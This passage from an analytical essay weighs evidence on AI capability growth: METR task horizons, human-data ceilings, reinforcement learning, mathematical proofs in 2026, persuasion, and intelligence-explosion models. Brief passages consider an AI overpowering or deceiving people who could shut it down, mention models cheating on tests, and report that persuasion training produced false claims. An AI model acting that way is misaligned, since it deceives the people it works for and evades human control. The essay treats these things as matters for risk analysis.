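3. Estimate how long each doubling will take, allowing for the possibility that each is quicker than the last.
4. Add time to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract time because AI will already be speeding up the research.

Step 3 can shorten the forecast considerably. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months and multiply the horizon by about 1,000. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take only 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at month 40. The argument for such growth is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from an hour to a day requires several. This is plausible, but METR found that ordinary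 exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that goes to infinity.

The scenario's accelerating line put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. On METR's chart, as Naam reads it, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early. In August 2025, though, the scenario had seemed to be failing. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, and one reader doubted that any model would come close to four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, was about 75 percent, when the scenario called for 85 percent by the end of the month.

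Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario's automated coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. The record is respectable for such a specific forecast, though the predictions for 2025 were the easy ones. The harder claims concern what happens after AI takes over the coding. On one of these, thezvi thinks research at Anthropic is already several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

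### How long are the tasks that AI completes at work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve scarce resources, and a single mistake seldom makes it fail the task. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

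In late 2026, Naam tested the trend against internal records from two AI companies. He calculated that AI completes research tasks with 80 percent reliability only if they would take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the Epoch index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. The original "AI 2027" line is more than 100 times too long.

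Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a problem. Naam accepts that a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The rest presumably comes from the messiness of real work.

A constant 33-fold gap would put real work only about a year and a half behind the benchmark, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

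OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contains enough data for a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, and put METR's type of curve through each month's two points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
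|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The 80 percent figures come from extending the curves to tasks far shorter than those used to fit them, so they are much less certain. They are still close to Naam's 16 minutes, and they suggest that he is right about the 80 percent horizon but that his conclusion depends heavily on using 80 percent. At 50 percent, the agents improved nearly as fast on real work as models did on METR's tasks.

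The two horizons can grow at such different rates because task length is no longer the main reason for failure. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for running finished models. If a company's work includes enough of the second kind, the average success rate may stay below 80 percent even for short tasks, however well the agents handle long ones. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the progress.

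METR's November update points to a similar weakness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this, or to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

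### Is succeeding half the time enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, objects to the 50 percent bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he argues that their main problem is unreliability, which a chart of 50 percent success hides. He is right that the bar makes a big difference. With *k* = 1 in the formula above, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has a 95 percent horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of under 10 minutes.

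METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects stricter horizons to do the same. If so, the 99 percent horizon is about 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the current pace. METR hasn't measured it because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. OpenAI's data gives reason for doubt, since the fitted *k* fell from about 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October, which means the stricter horizons fell further behind.

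Repeated attempts only partly make up for unreliability. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts per task would solve about 66 percent of all the tasks. The figure would be 97 percent if the same chance applied to every task. Someone would also have to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a research plan.

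### From the benchmark to research, and to danger

The most direct test of whether longer horizons bring real research ability is to have AI do research and measure the results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tried this in 2026, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated the budget at which people become the better value, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The newer models could therefore contribute something the older ones couldn't, but people did better with larger budgets. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

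Predicting how much research AI will take over also requires knowing how much of it consists of long tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) assumes that the number of tasks falls steadily with length, so that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the work still left to people. If that fraction were a third, ten doublings would leave less than 2 percent of that work. But nobody has measured how research divides by task length, and the remaining tasks may be difficult because they require judgment, in which case a longer horizon wouldn't help.

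METR's chart can't show on its own that a capable model is dangerous, because METR's tasks leave out much of what an AI would face if it tried to overpower people. It would have opponents who adapt, and one visible mistake might lead them to shut it down. For a plan like that, the 99 percent horizon matters more than the 50 percent one. Reliability matters less to a criminal who uses AI to attack thousands of computers, since most of the attacks can fail. A model could therefore be very dangerous as a tool for crime years before there was a danger of it overpowering people.

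Rein says METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because its main worries about catastrophe involve those skills. That focus makes task horizons more relevant to the capability premise than a general exam would be. Their growth is good evidence that AI is getting better at long technical tasks with checkable results, but much weaker evidence that AI could run a research programme or win a conflict with people.

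## Does training on human data keep a model at human level?

METR's chart mostly tracks AI learning to do work that people can already do. Most versions of the capability premise require AI that goes well beyond human ability. A common objection is that language models can't go that far because they learn from human writing.

### The ceiling argument

Pretraining rewards a network for giving a high probability to whatever a person wrote. Suppose 70 percent of the people who answer a question online get it right and the other 30 percent all make the same mistake. A model that gives those two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has an average loss of 0.61. A more accurate model that gives the right answer 99 percent and the wrong one 1 percent has a loss of 1.39, so training pushes it back towards the human error rate. The loss is always lowest when the model's probabilities match those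 in the data, so a model that fit human text perfectly would make human mistakes as often as people do.

Human text also contains no examples of work that nobody has done. A network can learn the style of proofs from thousands of examples, but it has no proof of an open problem to copy.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitation has made language models competent at a wide range of tasks. They doubt that imitation alone can make them superhuman at the important ones, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people already know. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse (2025), *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They imagine an AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical event by appealing to spirits,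 and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by testing their ideas against the world, which a model that only imitates does not do.

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He argued that because the model has no goal in the world, nothing that happens there can show that it was wrong.

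Sutton and Silver expect AI agents to surpass people by learning mainly from their own experience. Their argument is only against relying on human data to reach superintelligence, so it gives little reason to worry less about catastrophe if developers can add another route.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks the ceiling argument confuses predicting people with being like them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he imagines a web page where each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The page's author only had to choose the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough. Similarly, scientists write a results section by reporting what happened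 in their experiment, but a model that predicts the section has to work out how the experiment went.

He makes the same point about errors. A person can make an arithmetic slip without trying, but predicting that slip requires knowing a good deal about arithmetic and about the person. Similarly, an actress can play a character's mistakes perfectly without being as error-prone as the character.

This weakens the argument based on the 70 and 30 percent figures. Suppose half the people answering are careful and get the question right 95 percent of the time, while the other half are right only 45 percent of the time. A model that can infer from the writing which group a person belongs to can lower its average loss from 0.61 to 0.44. Training rewards it for learning the difference, and its developers can then ask for the careful answer. Models have become very good at recognising writers. thezvi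 reports that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 names the author of a text with at least 25 percent confidence, it is right 87 percent of the time.

So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. But this is a weak claim, because it holds for almost any task, including playing chess and calculating the digits of π, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted. Another commenter pointed out that you can't infer much about the loss a particular system will reach from the lowest possible loss on a task. Training may also do little to teach a network factoring, because learning it would hardly change the network's average loss.

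Models have already beaten people at the training task without becoming superhuman at much else. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text, and found them worse at it than even small language models that could barely hold a conversation. Gwern had used an estimate that put people well ahead. In a comment thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

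The ceiling argument is correct that a good imitator will by default produce human-quality work, and Yudkowsky is right that it may have better abilities than its work shows. To get superhuman results, developers have to draw out those abilities or train new ones, which they can do in several ways.

### Averaging out errors

The simplest way for a model to outperform the people it learned from is to avoid the mistakes that only some of them make. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a small Transformer to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games played by people rated up to 1000. When they picked its moves at random according to the probabilities it gave them, it played roughly like those people. When they almost always picked the move it rated most likely, it played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated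 500 points higher can expect to score about 95 percent against the weaker player.

The model worked like a vote among the players it was trained on. Weak players go wrong in many different ways, but the sensible move is often the most common one, so choosing the most common move avoids many blunders. The effect can be large. If 25 independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time.

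Averaging can give a model a crowd's best judgment, but it can't produce a move that the crowd would never consider. It also strengthens any error that most judges share, so if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 15 percent of the time. The chess result depended on the players making varied mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500, a modest club standard, showed no comparable improvement, which Zhang's team attributed to less variety in its data.

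### Combining what different people know

A model can also combine facts that no one person knows all of. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found such a combination in medical research. One set of papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to viscous blood, but the two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support. A language model is trained on far more of both literatures than Swanson had read.

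Reading everything isn't enough for a model to make discoveries, because it must also notice which facts belong together. People can easily mistake search for discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually done the useful work of finding published solutions that the mathematician who keeps the list of problems didn't know about.

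OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis a year later is a much better example. The mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, says the proof uses many ideas people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. If he is right, a new combination of human ideas was enough to settle a question he had never expected to see answered.

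### Learning from checked attempts

The most powerful way past human level is to stop rewarding the model for resembling people. When DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, it compared a network trained to predict human experts' moves with one that learned by playing itself. The network trained on human moves was better at predicting them, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6.

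Such programs never saw a human game, so human play didn't limit them. A language model can't start from nothing, because the space of possible sentences is too large to explore at random. It starts from human text instead. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones.

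The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for language models in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned as follows:

1. The developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained mostly on human text.
2. They gave it a problem with a known answer, told it to reason before answering, and collected a group of attempts.
3. A program scored each attempt. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for coding it ran the program against tests. There was also a reward for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format.
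4. The training algorithm compared each score with the group's average, and made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces rare successes.

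DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other methods. Its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers, which is again a form of averaging, raised the score to 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, in more stages. It first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, and retrained the base model on both sets. A last round of reinforcement learning used checked answers for reasoning and a model of human preferences for everything else.

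The formal argument for a ceiling no longer applies to step 4, because the scoring program gives full marks to a correct solution whether or not any person would have thought of it. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them, so it must already solve a problem occasionally for training on it to help.

### Does this training add ability?

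This limitation is behind a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or just makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Yang Yue and colleagues studied this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

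A made-up example shows why *k* matters. Suppose the base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance of solving each of four-fifths of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

Yue's team found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems involving images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models were far better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models could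 also solve nearly every problem the trained models could. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue's team read the reasoning behind the base models' successes on some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of those problems. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used another AI model to check the reasoning on a larger scale, and counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. Guessing doesn't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass its tests.

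Other researchers found that the kind of training matters. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed however many times it tried. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest, but on some mathematics problems Liu's team found the same narrowing that Yue's team had. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining two at a time. The model could then combine more than two, which suggests the training taught it a new skill built from old ones.

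Yue and his colleagues were probably right about the short training runs of early 2025, but their results don't establish a general limit. The distinction between gaining an ability and using it more reliably also matters less in practice than it seems. A base model that finds a proof once in a million attempts technically has the ability, but training that raises the rate to one in ten would change what people can do with it. The base model still matters a great deal because it determines which problems the model can start learning from. That fits Pachocki's account of OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs, which began only after the company moved to a better base model.

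### Model collapse

Training on checked attempts is a form of training on a model's own output, which a well-known result suggests should make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

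When each generation of models learns from text written by the one before, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents. The fact has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the first set, and once it is gone, no later model can recover it. Over many generations, the text becomes less varied and the models' own mistakes build up.

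The experiment replaced nearly all the human text at each step, and developers have no reason to do that. When Shumailov's team kept just 10 percent of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models don't collapse if each generation's text is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data lets the error grow without limit, while accumulating it keeps the error within about 1.6 times its starting value.

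Neither remedy explains how a model could *improve* by training on its own work. That takes outside information that wasn't in its training text. A program that rejects every wrong proof provides such information, because the model can then train only on the proofs that pass. Model collapse is therefore a danger for developers who fill their datasets with unfiltered machine-written text, but it isn't an argument against training on checked attempts.

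### Mathematics in 2026

AI has most clearly gone beyond the human level in mathematics. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had managed. Probably no single mathematician could match that, since the problems come from so many specialities, but the people who wrote the problems knew the answers.

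Open problems are a better test. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by itself, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. Many of the Erdős problems had received little attention, so this was a small step past what people had done. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the far better-known Jacobian conjecture. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

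Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, specifies where a certain function can equal zero, and therefore how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians regarded it as perhaps the most important open problem in their field.

The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, rather than something easier with a similar name. Several separate checkers also accepted the proof. These checkers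 ran on a copy with no executable code, in case something in the original could interfere with them. AI models often cheat on programming tests, but it is hard to see how one could have cheated here.

Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, which the certificate doesn't cover. By his account in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The work was therefore joint, but Claude supplied steps that nobody had found in 167 years.

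It is less clear whether the proof required new ideas. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, says it is too early to tell how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. Mathematicians value new concepts because they explain why a statement is true, and nobody fully understands this proof yet, though thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to make it much shorter, cutting it to 76,000 lines.

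A system that can settle questions that defeated generations of experts is superhuman at settling those questions. This is true even if the proof turns out to combine known techniques, which would mean that AI has only used human ideas more thoroughly than people do. The results therefore refute the claim that a model which starts from human data must stay at human level. Sutton could still fairly doubt that imitation alone would get a model this far, since developers now also train these models heavily on checked answers.

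Experts in the field also predicted this poorly. In August, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a lower bound on a related question from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Anthropic may have been right about the techniques, but the proof arrived within about three months.

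### Persuasion

AI now appears to beat experts at persuasion too, even though no program can check whether an argument is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuasion lacks an automatic checker, but researchers can still measure it. They can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation, or count donations, and repeat this thousands of times. An earlier study by Hackenburg's team, of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, showed that developers can use such data to train models to be more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. A model can also recall and organise facts faster than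 any human debater, so some of its advantage may come from speed and breadth rather than a deeper understanding of people.

These persuasion results matter more for risk arguments than the mathematical ones, because persuasion is a direct way to gain influence. But persuading a stranger to donate in one conversation is much easier than deceiving suspicious people who can compare notes for months. Anyone training a model to do the latter would have very few results to learn from.

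### Where checks are slow

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that data could limit progress much more in some fields than in others. People may struggle to provide useful examples for a superhuman system to copy, so it has to learn from results. Mathematics and coding give results within seconds, but progress in biology may depend on slow, expensive and noisy experiments. A model that could try a million drugs in a day would probably learn to choose them extremely well, but nobody can run that many trials. They think AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally.

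Good prose takes few resources to produce but is hard to score. thezvi still calls AI remarkably bad at writing, and quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds that models write better detective fiction when she asks them to predict the next scene of an obscure novel than when she asks them to write one. This is one reader's judgment, but we would expect it if pretraining had given the models a better grasp of fiction than their later training lets them show. The problem here is what developers reward, and models still learn more about writing fiction from human text.

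Strategy against intelligent opponents is probably the hardest case. A general or a head of government makes a few major decisions, learns the results years later and can't rerun any of them. Historical records help, but they mostly describe what people tried. Averaging and wide reading could still make AI a better strategist than most people. Skills learned on mathematics might also carry over, but nobody has shown that they carry over far enough to make it superhuman. There is little evidence of superhuman skill in strategy, the field where the capability premise most depends on it.

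AI research is somewhere in between. An agent can see within hours whether a change helps a small model learn faster, but large training runs and new research directions take much longer to judge.

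## How could automated AI research lead to superintelligence?

AI research matters more to the capability premise than any other field, because AI that does it well can help to build better AI. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop with two parts:

1. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, so a company that runs them has, in effect, a larger research workforce.
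2. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

They call it an intelligence explosion if the loop compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code speed up progress while the number of chips stays roughly the same.

### The automated laboratory

A seed AI was supposed to become more intelligent by editing its own code. An automated laboratory would instead work much as human laboratories do now. AI systems would propose changes, test them on small models, and then train a successor by pretraining and reinforcement learning. They wouldn't have to understand their own parameters, but they would need many chips and, at present, months for each large training run. They would reach human-level research ability before surpassing it, and would take over more of the work as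 they improved, so at least the company running the laboratory should be able to see the process start.

The automated research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

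Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The true number could be below even that range, because the agents in those tests were not experts, and an AI that did expert work might have to reason for much longer. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to free the chips. But even a hundredth of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, who could work around the clock.

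Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and code, and the company runs the improved AI on the chips it already has.
- In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which existing factories then have to make.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and better machinery for them.

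The loops differ most in speed. Ord notes that an AI might improve the software around a model within seconds, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The software loop gets the most attention because it is the fastest, but it has to work without any extra chips.

### When does the loop speed up?

Most models of the software loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for ordinary research:

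*dA/dt* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the quality of AI software, usually measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and *dA/dt* is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall scale. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

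Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the available compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

*dA/dt* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(*dA/dt*)/*A* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

With *C* fixed, only *A*^(λ−β) changes, so the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

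| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate varies as | *A*^0.2 | *A*^−0.1 |
| Change of pace | Doubles when *A* has grown 32-fold | Halves when *A* has grown about 1,000-fold |
| Length of each doubling | 13 percent shorter than the last | 7 percent longer than the last |
| Time to a 1,000-fold gain, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months | 26 months | 63 months |

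Intuitively, *r* is the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the research doubles the software, and therefore the workforce, one and a half times, which is more growth than the next doubling requires. If *r* is 0.8, the workforce grows by less than the next doubling requires.

The last row of the table shows that the threshold matters less in practice than in theory. Even with *r* at 0.8, which counts as a "fizzle", the software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about five years on the same chips.

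Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on *A*. His threshold is also 1, but the first case in the table has an *r* of 1.2 in his notation.

### What is *r*?

The usual method is to compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) does this for several areas of AI and argues that an explosion is a real possibility. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields. An earlier study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) produced an estimate below 1. Tadepalli collects these figures and adds an estimate based mainly on the efficiency of finished models rather than of training.

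| Source | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of these estimates point to acceleration, but three of the five ranges extend well below 1. The data are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Most estimates also measure the efficiency of training, although the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running models. But they mostly ignore improvements after pretraining, so the true *r* could be higher. Naam is much more pessimistic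 in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and tentatively calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how fast an explosion might be:

1. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate varies as *A*^0.39.
2. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.
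3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is their figure for how quickly software has recently doubled the efficiency of training.
4. For progress to become ten times as fast, *A* must double about 8.5 times. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks.

As Chan and colleagues say, the calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and nothing else gets in the way. It also depends on a very high λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. For that to happen, researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. Halving both λ (to 0.7) and β would leave *r* unchanged, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. So *r*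 determines whether progress accelerates, but forecasting how quickly requires separate values for λ and β.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers might immediately make progress much faster.

### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, because growth would have to keep accelerating while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. Curves that fit past data can be badly wrong about the future. A 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now 2026 and the population is a little over eight billion.

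He also argues that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Farm research in rich countries cost over 60 percent more in 1991 than in 1971, while crop yields grew more slowly.

This is true, but it doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen, because β already accounts for it and the workforce also grows in the software loop. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but every estimate in the table allows for some increase in difficulty.

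Computer chips, one of Thorstad's main examples, look favourable to an explosion on this measure. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the same period, so research effort had to double a little over four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. There was no explosion because better chips didn't do the research on the next chips. The figure for labour alone would be lower, since the effort includes spending on equipment, but the example shows that *r* can be far above 1 even when research costs rise steeply.

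Thorstad's point about how long the growth must last is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits of computation and physics. Nobody knows whether this would happen after three doublings of efficiency or thirty, and past data can't show where the limit is. After three, AI would be only eight times as efficient as when the explosion began.

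### Experiments need chips

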